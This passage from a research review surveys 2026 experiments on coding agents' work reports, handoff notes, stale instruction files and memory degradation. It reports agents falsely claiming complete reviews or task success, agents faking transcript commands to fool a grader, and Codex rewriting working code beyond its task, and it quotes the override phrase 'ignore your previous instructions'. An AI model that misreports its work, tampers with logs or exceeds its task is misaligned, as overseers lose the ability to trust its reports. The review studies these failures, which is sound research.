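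Models misled users in different ways. When Opus 5 left files unopened, it always either admitted this or falsely claimed a complete review. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only eight of its 82 incomplete runs but said nothing about coverage in 54. A brief that omits its coverage can still be strictly faithful, but it doesn't help a user who asked how much was reviewed.

The figures probably understate the problem, because an agent that opened every file but read only a little of each would pass the test even if it claimed to have read them all in full. Among the runs that counted as opening every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

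#### Missed defects

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 1.8 times as many of the planted defects as agents that had opened every file. Unread evidence explains much of the difference. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% when they had not. The ratio is less certain than it looks, because Smyth and colleagues pooled all five tasks. Some tasks had larger collections and subtler defects, which would make agents both skip more files and miss more defects.

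Agents that admitted to gaps missed the most defects, partly because many of these runs involved the difficult proofs. An honest report is therefore not evidence of good work, but it does give readers a reason to check the work again, which a false claim of completeness removes.

Reading a file did not always prevent a model from misreporting it. In a follow-up check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model approved the proof after restating the step correctly, as if the file contained the correct version. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and described the standard version. An agent could similarly describe a commit as the usual fix for a bug when the code does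 something slightly different. A log of which files the agent opened would not reveal this error.

#### Delegating to other agents

Coding agents can delegate parts of a job to subagents, which do the work and return summaries. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate in half of 1,200 runs and forbade delegation in the other half.

| | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
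|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with unopened files | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Share of those runs that misled | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Share of all runs that misled | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues stress the fourth row and conclude that delegation doesn't make agents more honest. But the last row, which follows from their figures, shows that a user who required delegation would have received a misleading report about a third less often, simply because the agents finished the job more often.

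When a review has gaps, an agent that delegated the work is less likely to disclose them in its report. One explanation is that the main agent never sees what its subagents skipped. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. When this happens, the main agent is relying on inherited records even within a single task.

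#### Possible causes and limits

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training teaches agents to make their work look finished. A grader that sees only the final report will reward a convincing one whether or not the work is complete. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its model o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Yet the three GPT-5.6 models, which came after that change, misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The experiment did not vary the training, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

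The choice of tasks limits how far the rates apply. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have put that model at a disadvantage. Misleading reports are mainly a risk in long, tedious work, which people are especially unlikely to check themselves. The rates do not imply that half of all reports on small bug fixes would be misleading.

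Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge is a smaller worry. Software determined which files the agent had opened, so the judge only had to decide what the agent had claimed about them. It could still misread vague wording, particularly when deciding whether the agent had made a false claim or no claim at all.

### Reports that admit failure

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the harder job of building or improving other agents. The tasks included creating a translator for scientific papers from a written description and raising the score of an existing web-search agent. Most results were poor. Agents built from scratch averaged 11.2 points out of 100 on cases their builders had not seen.

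For two of the three types of task, the researchers compared the builders' 61 final reports with their logs, their files and the feedback they had received. In 40 reports, the builder claimed to have completed the work, and nine of these reports conflicted with the builder's own records. In the other 21, the builder admitted to partial completion or failure, and none of these reports conflicted with the records. If such admissions were unrelated to accuracy, the chance of all nine conflicting reports falling among the 40 would be less than 2%.

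The standard was narrow: if a builder claimed that its agent worked and the agent then failed on new cases, the claim did not count as contradicted. That explains how so many builders could report completion and deliver something that barely worked without their reports being marked as contradicted. It also helps explain why the rate here, nine in 61, is lower than the 37.24% in SWE-chat. AI tools proposed the labels, which the researchers then reviewed. With only nine contradicted reports, a few changed judgements would alter the rate substantially.

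In one of the nine, a builder using GPT-5.5 went through several rounds of changes, and the benchmark kept the third, which had scored best. The builder's final report described improvements it had made to a program file in the fourth round, but the delivered file was identical to the one the builder had started with. A maintainer who relied on the report would look for safeguards that the project doesn't have. Linking each report to the exact version it describes would make this mistake easy to catch.

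In another case, Qwen3.6 wrote that its research agent was complete and validated, and that every citation led to its source. One round earlier, the agent had scored 5 out of 100 on both test cases, with feedback that no citations matched. Qwen3.6 had this feedback in its own log, so better access to information would not have helped.

The agents that these builders produced could misreport as well. Wang and colleagues looked at 33 deliveries in which a builder had added features to an existing product. In 13, the finished product reported results at run time that its own records contradicted. One reported applying a change exactly once, but its records showed that it had never applied the change locally.

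Together with OverclaimBench, these results suggest a rough rule: readers can believe an agent when it admits that something is missing, though the rest of the work may still be bad, but they need to check its claim that work is complete. The rule fails if agents stop mentioning problems, because a report that mentions none could then describe either successful work or work with undisclosed gaps. In OverclaimBench, Grok-4.6 already left the gaps unmentioned in most of its incomplete reviews, even though the instructions had asked how it scoped them.

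### Gaps and forgeries in the log

All of these comparisons assume that the log is genuine and complete, but often it isn't complete enough. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of the 395 admitted claims they collected, because the records did not show what state the work had been in. A log may show that an agent deployed a new version without showing which version was running an hour later. Nobody can restore the original machine from the transcripts to run the missing check.

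A log can also contain false entries if the agent can write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a grader to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked commands. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and the ordinary sessions that Yang and colleagues studied show no sign of such tampering. A project that uses logs as evidence should still keep them where the agent can't change them.

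## Experiments on how later agents use the records they inherit

An inaccurate note causes most of its harm when another agent relies on it. Several experiments in 2026 measured how agents used records they had inherited. They found that records can save a later agent a great deal of work, but that agents often follow outdated ones.

### What a handoff note saves

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted one agent partway through a programming task and had another finish it. The 75 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real problems from open-source projects. An agent running on Qwen3.6-27B began each task, and software stopped it after its first edit, after its first test result, or after the first edit that followed a failed test. This produced 181 handoff points.

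At each point, a new agent received the half-finished files either alone or with the full log, free-form notes, or structured notes. Software filled in some fields of the structured notes, such as the changed files and the latest test command, and a model wrote the rest, including what remained uncertain. The table shows the median number of events (actions by the agent and responses from its tools) and, in brackets, the share of tasks solved.

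| New agent's model | Files only | Full log | Free-form notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 (46.4%) | 41 (52.5%) | 53 (51.4%) | 55 (50.8%) |
| Gemma | 49 (42.5%) | 21 (49.2%) | 33 (44.2%) | 39 (43.6%) |
| Devstral | 175 (34.3%) | 73 (49.2%) | 123 (43.6%) | 125 (44.8%) |

Records cut the median number of events by 20% to 59%. The full log reduced it the most, but it made the first prompt about nine times as long as the notes did, and the log of a longer project would soon become unmanageable.

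The effect on solved tasks was smaller and less consistent. Among the versions with notes, only Devstral's gains were too large to attribute to chance, and many of them came from leaving finished work alone. Devstral solved 17 more tasks with free-form notes than with the files only, and 13 of those were tasks the first agent had already fixed. Without a record, Devstral broke 14 of 61 finished fixes. In the 110 cases where work remained, free-form notes raised the number solved from 26 to 31 for Qwen and from 15 to 18 for Devstral, but lowered it from 19 to 17 for Gemma.

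When KC and Budathoki read individual runs, they found notes that omitted an exact test command or an important warning. They also found new agents that relied too much on the first agent's interpretation and continued with an unproductive approach.

The prompt may have limited that second problem, because it instructed every new agent to treat the notes as historical evidence, "not ground truth," and to check important claims against the files. Such a warning may not be usual practice, and the experiment didn't test agents without it. Agents that trusted their notes more might save more steps, but would probably also inherit more mistakes. The event counts also leave out the work of writing the notes, and each run of the main experiment included only one handoff.

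Commit histories can also help later agents. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, collected 453 changes in which agents had broken tests that used to pass. They had a model split each change into a series of smaller commits with messages, then asked two other models to fix the broken code. The history raised the repair rate from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% for the other. The repair agents also saw which commit an automatic search had identified as the likely cause, so the improvement can't be attributed to the messages alone.

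### Which records agents open

Agents mostly use documents written for agents. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 557 sessions from SWE-chat, the source of the work reports that Yang and colleagues checked, and found 3,033 instances of an agent searching for, reading or writing a document. Instruction files accounted for 35.4% of these, agents' working notes (such as plans and review logs) for 25.1%, and changelogs for 0.7%. Errors in instruction files and working notes are therefore more likely to affect later sessions than errors in changelogs, which probably mislead people more often than agents.

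The true share for instruction files is probably higher, because Gao and Chen could not count files that the software loads automatically at the start of a session. But the sample overrepresented some agents and long sessions. After correction for this bias, the two kinds of agent document made up about half of what agents consulted and about two thirds of what they wrote.

Agents ran tests within three steps after consulting a document in 0.5% of cases, compared with 2.2% at other moments in the same sessions. A difference remained after Gao and Chen accounted for the stage of the work. This doesn't support the idea that agents routinely test what they read, but it also doesn't prove that reading makes them less careful, since an agent that is still reading plans may have nothing to test yet.

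*Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026) describes how Claude Code searches a project's Git history for the commit that introduced a bug. In 234 of 237 runs, the agent's first request to Git was for the list of past commits. In 129 runs, it asked only for the commits' identifiers and the first lines of their messages. An agent that searches this way uses the messages to decide which diffs to open, so a misleading first line could keep it from seeing the right diff.

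### How often instruction files are out of date

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, checked the instruction files of 356 projects with a program that detects outdated documentation. It found references to parts of the code that no longer seemed to exist in 23.0% of the projects.

In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 references to files and folders in the instruction files of 3,346 projects. They couldn't find the target of about 5% of the references, but after reading samples by hand they estimated that only 2.2% were real errors. The rate for README files, the introductions that projects write for people, was 3.5%. When a code change made a reference wrong, somebody corrected it in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit.

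These results are compatible because a project makes about 12 such claims on average. If 2.2% of claims are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, about 24% of projects will have at least one. Errors probably cluster in neglected projects, which would lower that figure. An agent can therefore usually trust any one path, even though many projects will have a false one.

Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were much less reliable. The code already broke 33 of 184 such rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. These 33 rules were false from the start rather than outdated. Ghimire and Damian conclude that such rules often describe the design a team wants, which an agent could easily mistake for the current one.

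### A test command that ran no tests

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of stale instructions using three real ones from active projects: a command for running tests, the steps for adding a component, and the location of some code. Each had been correct until the maintainers moved some files, and each had stayed in the instruction file through later edits.

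The researchers ran 22 bug-fixing tasks with the instruction left stale, corrected or removed. They used Claude Code with Haiku 5.5 and with Sonnet 5.5, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

| Instruction | Stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
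| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Most of the differences between the rows come from the tasks. In the first project, agents had to check every fix with the tests that the command named, while no task in the third project needed the file whose location was wrong. In the second project, agents used the old path in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, but in only 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function.

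The stale test command's failure was easy to miss. The command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so the testing program found no tests and stopped with an error. But the agents had passed its output through another program, usually `tail`, which keeps only the last few lines. The computer reported only that this second program had worked, so Claude Code recorded the whole command as a success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix ran no tests. This never happened with the corrected command.

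In all 40 Sonnet runs, the agent went on to find and run the real tests, but in two of the 38 Haiku runs where it had used the old path, it never did. Agents fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs whether the command was stale, corrected or missing. In four of the eight tasks, all 15 Sonnet runs produced identical code. An evaluation of only success rates or finished code would not have revealed the problem.

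The harm from the stale command was extra work. Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls with it and 5.8 with the corrected command. This result is tentative because the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference. Two extra calls add little work to one session, but every later session that needs the command may repeat them.

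No agent repaired an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Agents used an old path in 133 runs. In 21 of those, the final reply mentioned the problem, but none of these replies suggested correcting the line. The task was only to fix a bug, so the agents may have considered the file outside their job. Agents are able to edit such files, as Gao and Chen counted 692 pull requests by agents that changed an AGENTS.md. When an agent works around a false instruction without mentioning it, the maintainer has no reason to correct the instruction.

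Deleting the line worked less well than correcting it. When the test command was missing, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests, which took as many calls as recovering from the stale command. In the project with the moved component folder, some agents guessed the old location from the layout of the code.

The experiment used three instructions, small bugs and two models from one company, so it can't show how often stale instructions cause trouble in general. It does show that a false path is relatively easy to handle, since a program can check whether a path exists. *Codified Context* (2026), an account of one complex project, describes a similar safeguard. Outdated documents had at least twice led agents to write code that conflicted with recent restructuring, so the project now warns agents at the start of a session when code has changed but its documentation hasn't.

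### Instruction files that contradict the code

A false path eventually causes an error, but an outdated convention may not, because code can run whether it follows the old convention or the new one. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file gave one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might tell agents to report messages with `print` when the code used Python's logging system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project. Each feature involved four or five choices between the two conventions.

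The agents followed the instruction file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Xu and Wu then repeated the runs after adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. In that sentence, they told agents to follow the code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report each conflict.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
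| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that reported the conflict, with the sentence | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, with the sentence | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

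Claude Code usually pointed out that the existing code broke the rules in the file, but followed the file anyway. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this behaviour to where each text appears in the model's input. Claude Code places the instruction file in a user message just before the task and tells the model to follow it "exactly as written," which is close to the opposite of the warning KC and Budathoki gave their agents. The model sees the code only as tool output, when it opens a file. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that a web page or file containing "ignore your previous instructions" can't take control of an agent. On this account, the same training leads the model to give a stale line in an instruction file priority over the code,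 and the added sentence works because it is also an instruction and addresses this conflict directly.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the sentence told the agents what to do and they might have obeyed it whatever the reason for their earlier behaviour. A more direct test would put the same outdated line in an ordinary file that the agent has to open, and check whether the agent still follows it. The emphatic wording in Claude Code is probably not essential, because Codex adds no such wording and followed the file even more often.

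It is also debatable whether following the file was a mistake, because a line such as "Use print" can describe either how the code looks or how the team wants new code to look. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was out of date. In a project halfway through a change, the file may be newer than most of the code. Ghimire and Damian cite a rule against importing a library that the team is replacing. An agent with the added sentence might keep using that library because the old code does. The instruction to report conflicts would at least alert somebody to the conflict.

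Having no written rule may sometimes be better than having a wrong one. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents chose the better way of writing code every time the written standard recommended it, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard recommended the worse way. With the stale test command, by contrast, deleting the line left Sonnet with as much work as before. An agent has to rediscover a missing command, but it can often copy a missing convention from the surrounding code.

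### Remembered constraints and past successes

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) found that agents often don't follow the links from inherited memories to the evidence behind them. Agents in a business scenario inherited six one-line memories from earlier sessions and could look up the sources of two. According to one memory, a certain discount had driven customers away and nobody should use it again. In some runs, a newer record had withdrawn that ban, and an agent that looked up the memory's source would also see the newer record.

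Agents looked up the source of the ban about a fifth of the time. When the ban was out of date, most agents never looked for the newer record, and 116 of 150 decisions still followed the ban. When the software made sure that agents saw the newer record, 145 of 150 decisions followed it instead, so the agents could use the correction once they had seen it.

The wording of the memory affected how often agents checked it. When Nakayashiki removed the bad result and the ban from the memory, agents looked up its source 66.9% of the time. A firm statement apparently made the matter seem settled. The problem largely disappeared when agents could look up four sources instead of two, and a general instruction to check memories that limit a possible choice also worked. The scenario did not involve code, but a commit message with a warning such as "never narrow this range" is a similar record.

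An agent's own past success can also mislead it. In *Experience Rot* (2026), Xu, Yin and colleagues had agents use simple calendar, task-list and mail services, then changed a detail without announcing it. In one test, an agent scheduled an event and listed the participants in a field named "attendees." The researchers then renamed the field "guests." The calendar service still accepted requests that used the old name but ignored the participants, so an agent that repeated its earlier request created an event with nobody invited.

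The next table shows how often six models succeeded at the final task. In the version with incomplete documentation, the service's manual gave the range of a value, such as 1 to 4 for priority, but not which end of the range was highest.

| Agent's experience | Incomplete documentation | Complete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88–100% |
| Still valid | 100% | 100% |
| Out of date | 23% | 26–49% |

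Past experience thus helped agents a great deal while it remained valid, but once it was out of date, they did worse than agents with no experience. Experienced agents rarely consulted the documentation before acting. Sometimes they used an old field name even though the tool description gave the new one. When the documentation was complete, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with the agent telling the user that it had done the task.

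Outdated experience did less harm, but still some, when agents relied on written notes instead of the earlier conversation. On tasks that required information from an earlier session, Xu, Yin and colleagues found that the success rate was 53 percentage points lower with outdated experience than with valid experience when agents had the conversation, and 20 to 30 points lower when they had memory files, retrieved notes or saved scripts. Most of the memory files had recorded the old field or value, which was accurate when the agent wrote it.

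Announcing that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling agents to read the documentation raised success to 99% when the instruction came with the final request, but lowered it to 29% when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a session. Agents obeyed the system prompt in the earlier task and then mostly stopped obeying it. This complicates Xu and Wu's explanation, because an instruction's formal priority was not enough to make agents follow it. Its distance from the current request also seems to matter.

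Even when placed next to the request, the instruction did not help if the documentation lacked the answer. Telling agents to check what the service had stored raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but it also more than doubled the number of model calls.

Many studies of agent memory use histories that the researchers wrote themselves, which can make outdated experience look much less harmful. When Xu, Yin and colleagues replaced an agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one that included a check of the result, success with outdated experience rose from 46% to 88%, because the agents copied the check along with the rest of the procedure. When the hand-written history lacked the check, success was 58%. Including the check shrank the measured drop in success from outdated experience to 11 percentage points, compared with 54 when agents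 used their own histories. Studies that use tidy histories may therefore be testing agents with better habits than they would have learned from their own work.

The services were small and artificial, and none of the changes produced an error. Many real services would reject an unknown field, which would alert the agent. The results apply best to changes that produce no error, such as a change in what a number means.

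### Finding the right memory and still getting it wrong

A better search tool would not prevent all of these failures. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know when to rely on memories of a user's beliefs and preferences. In tests of the small model Qwen3-8B with three memory systems, 61% to 62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. But on questions where a memory conflicted with evidence, LightMem (one of the three) and a fourth system, SuperMemory, failed mainly because they hadn't retrieved what the agent needed.

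Models had particular difficulty answering correctly when an old record was kept beside its replacement. In one set of questions about user preferences that had changed, a system called A-Mem retrieved both the old and new preferences in 98.6% of cases, but the model answered only 24.1% of those cases correctly. With another system, Mem0, accuracy was 53.1% when it retrieved only the new preference and 26.4% when it retrieved both.

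Given the whole conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, answered 77.7% of the questions about changed preferences correctly, compared with 27.8% for Qwen3-8B. The questions were about personal preferences, so the percentages don't carry over to software projects. But project histories also keep old decisions beside new ones, and an agent that finds both has to work out which one applies.

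### The missing test of false commit messages

Researchers appear not to have published any experiment that measures how a deliberately planted false commit message or changelog entry affects a later agent. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) tests how well agents organise changes into commits, but does not establish whether a better history helps the agents that read it.

The closest evidence about commit messages comes from one attempt in which Jiang, Kim and colleagues saw an agent repeatedly reconsider a correct repair because it conflicted with a misleading message. They had not planted the message, and a single attempt can't show how often this happens.

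Other kinds of false text have misled models in similar work. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) describes a test that gave models explanatory comments in code. Another model had generated these comments from the faulty version of the program, so they described the bug as if it were intended. All the models did the same or slightly worse with the comments than without them. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that carefully written pull-request information can lead AI reviewers to miss known security flaws. That is a deliberate attack at the time of review, so an honest mistake in an old commit may have a different effect.

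The missing experiment would not be hard to set up, because Zhang and colleagues have already produced nearly 20,000 commit messages with known errors. Researchers could put such messages into the histories of projects with bugs to fix, then compare agents that see the false message, the true message or no message. They would also need to record which diffs the agents opened and what they reported, because a success rate can miss a lot, as the stale test command shows.

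## Experiments on records rewritten from earlier records

Agents may rewrite a progress file in every session. After a few weeks, a new agent reads a summary of earlier summaries, and no agent has seen all the work that summary describes. Experiments with a single handoff can't show what happens to a fault in the file over that many rewrites.

The login fix can illustrate four ways an error persists. Suppose an agent wrongly writes in the progress file that the login service rejects expired tokens only with code 401. Later agents may copy the line whenever they update the file. Deleting it may not help, because an agent may already have written code that checks only for 401, and the next agent to read that code may infer the same rule. The first agent may also have seen a rejection with code 403 and left it out, so a later agent that sees another has nothing to compare it with. Finally, the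 claim may spread to a commit message and the release notes, and an agent that finds it in three places may take that as confirmation, although all three come from the same mistake.

### A chain of eight agents

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Yibo Liu, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on repeated rewriting, which uses 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one of them, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has first made one further move. If the agent takes more than three moves, everything stops. The agent isn't told these rules or the goal. A row of five marks shows its progress, and its score for an attempt is the highest mark it reached.

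The worlds are artificial so that the right answer is known. Their rules consist of 323 separate facts, five to eight per world, and each world has a designer's note that covers all its facts in at most 300 characters. One of the weaker models reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts with this note and 0.6% without it. Layouts and starting values changed between attempts, so an agent gained only from passing on rules, not routes.

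Liu had a single agent make eight attempts, remembering all of them, and compared it with a chain of eight agents that made one attempt each. Each agent in the chain received only a note of up to 300 characters from the previous agent, and wrote a new note for the next. The table gives average scores out of 5, which for the chain and the single agent cover the last four attempts.

| Model | No information | Chain | Single agent | Told the rules | Share of learning lost |
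|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

The last column shows the gap between the chain's score and the single agent's as a fraction of the single agent's gain over having no information. All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight generations, the chain had reached the score that a single agent reached after 2.5 to 4.1 attempts. The chain's scores were still rising at the end, so the handoffs slowed learning without stopping it.

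### Where the loss arises

Unlike the single-agent setup, the chain changes agents, uses short text, and bases each note on the previous one. Liu ran two more chains to separate the effects of these differences. The table shows the scores of gpt-6.1-sol on the ten worlds where it lost the most.

| Arrangement | What the writer of each note reads | What the next attempt starts from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
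| Ordinary chain (R) | The previous note and one attempt | 300-character note | 1.65 |
| Chain with notes from the record (C) | The record of every attempt so far | 300-character note | 3.47 |
| Chain without notes (F) | – | The record of every earlier attempt | 4.29 |
| Single agent (M) | – | Its own memory of every earlier attempt | 4.24 |

Each row differs from the next in one respect, so the total loss splits into three parts:

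$$M-R=(M-F)+(F-C)+(C-R)$$

$$2.59=-0.05+0.82+1.82$$

The first part is the cost of changing the agent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A new agent that can read the whole record does as well as the one that lived through it. Fitting the record into 300 characters costs 0.82 marks, or 32% of the loss. The remaining 1.82 marks, or 70%, come from summarising summaries. (The percentages add up to 100 once the small negative part is included.)

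Summarising summaries accounted for 82% of the loss for gpt-6-astra on its own ten worst worlds. It accounted for only 40% for gpt-5.6-terra, and a single compression caused about as much loss, probably because a weaker model is also worse at summarising a full record.

The 70% figure may be somewhat too high, because each model played only three chains per world, and picking the worlds with the largest losses also tends to pick those where the ordinary chain scored low by chance. Across all 56 worlds, letting the writer see the record raised gpt-6.1-sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, which recovers 61% of the loss.

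### Why the record helps and better instructions don't

An agent that makes one attempt at the world with the dials might see a lamp blink shortly before everything stops. It can't tell whether the lamp mattered, so it either writes down a guess or leaves the lamp out. Comparing several attempts would reveal the pattern, but no writer in the ordinary chain can do that. A writer with the full record can, and can state the rule in the same 300 characters. On the 12 worlds where Liu has graded both kinds of note for gpt-6.1-sol, late notes written from the record contained 47% of the facts, compared with 24% for ordinary notes.

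The chain lost more marks in harder worlds, which supports this explanation. In the 13 worlds where gpt-6.1-sol, working as a single agent, first reached the goal within two attempts, the chain lost 0.03 marks. It lost 0.62 in worlds that took the agent three or four attempts, and 1.01 in those that took longer or that the agent never solved. Stronger models still have this problem, because they lose most on harder worlds that they can only just work out.

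Changing the writer's instructions had little effect on the scores, and no instruction can restore an observation the writer never saw. With the ordinary request and 300 characters, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.65 on its ten worst worlds. It scored 1.98 when told to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one, and 1.57 when told to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. At 1,500 characters, asking it to mark what it had verified and record what it couldn't explain lowered the score from 3.83 to 3.49.

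More space improved the result from 1.65 to 3.83. A longer note has room for raw observations as well as conclusions, so a later agent can still combine them. But doubling the limit again, to 3,000 characters, brought no further gain, and a 300-character note written from the record did nearly as well, at 3.47.

Liu therefore recommends storing the raw record outside the agent's working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. That was easy with eight short attempts, but the log of a real project may be far too long to read in full. The writer would then have to search it, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain. Liu also doesn't claim that the loss would be the same size in software work.

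The comparison still suggests that project knowledge built up over several sessions is most at risk. An agent can learn the right test command in one session, so a short note should preserve it. An intermittent fault that takes five sessions to understand is more like the dials. Such knowledge can be lost when agents rewrite progress files or when software repeatedly compacts a long conversation that already begins with a summary. The commit history is less at risk, because Git normally keeps every message as its author wrote it. A changelog built from those messages describes the code only indirectly, but it need not be based on the previous changelog.

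### How long facts and errors last

Liu also had a model grade each fact in every note, and these grades can be used to estimate how long a statement lasts. For gpt-6.1-sol, 89% of correct facts were still correct in the next note, and 14% of missing facts appeared in the next note. Of the wrong versions, 60% were repeated, 16% were corrected, and the rest were presumably dropped.

Let p be the share of facts that a note contains correctly. If these rates apply to every fact and every rewrite, the share in the next note is:

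$$p_{\text{next}}=0.89\,p+0.14\,(1-p)$$

The share stops changing when the facts lost equal the facts gained:

$$p=\frac{0.14}{0.14+0.11}=0.56$$

This treats wrong facts as missing, which makes little difference because wrong facts have a 16% chance of becoming correct and missing facts have a 14% chance. It also assumes that a fact that appears is correct, and that what happens to it depends only on the previous note.

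The first notes contained 30% of the facts. From there, the formula predicts 48% in the fifth note, 53% in the eighth and 56% in the long run. The observed share reached 50% by the fifth note and stayed there. The gap probably arises because some facts are harder to discover than others. The easy ones enter the notes early, and a single attempt seldom reveals the rest. On the 12 worlds with graded notes of both kinds, which include the ten worst, a missing fact appeared only 8% of the time.

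The same rates give the chance that a statement survives several rewrites in a row:

| Statement in a note by gpt-6.1-sol | After one rewrite | After three | After seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fact | 89% | 70% | 44% |
| Wrong version of a fact | 60% | 22% | 3% |

The 22% figure is 0.6³. The same calculation gives 12% for gpt-6-astra, which repeated wrong versions 49% of the time. Both figures are right only if every error is equally likely to be repeated. If some errors are much harder to notice than others, a few will last far longer than the average would lead one to expect.

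Errors therefore faded faster than facts, and they were rare to begin with. In gpt-6.1-sol's late notes, 50% of the facts were correct, 6% were wrong, and about 44% were missing, so a check for false claims alone would have missed most of the damage.

That 6% covers only the facts on the designer's list, but an agent can also invent rules about things that aren't on it. A second reader classified everything in the late notes for gpt-6.1-sol's ten worst worlds, where the agent hadn't worked out the rules. False claims made up 18% of the notes and true rules 16%, while the rest described single attempts.

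### Faulty summaries of correct work

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave the writer correct solutions, which ruled out the kind of confusion about the worlds that might explain the failures in the chains. The experiment used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any notes. After each puzzle, the model updated a file of general lessons with access to the correct solution. By the tenth round of updates, it solved only 52.6% of the same 19 puzzles. When it wrote the lessons in a single pass over all the solutions, it still solved every puzzle.

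The drop also appeared in ten repeated runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe three causes. Models grouped puzzles that didn't belong together, fitted their lessons too closely to a few examples, and removed the conditions under which a lesson held, as when the warning in the login example became a rule.

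Newer models that managed their own notes showed a milder pattern. The table gives their accuracy on 50 new puzzles.

| Model | Without notes | Best result with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four declined from their best result, but Claude Sonnet 5 still ended above its starting point. We should expect some decline, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually a lucky one. With 50 puzzles, a fall of ten percentage points means five fewer puzzles solved.

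On several standard agent tasks, models that received raw logs of past work did about as well as models that received lessons drawn from those logs. Agents that could choose between keeping a solved example and turning it into a lesson mostly kept the example, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to write lessons.

### False claims that outlast the evidence against them

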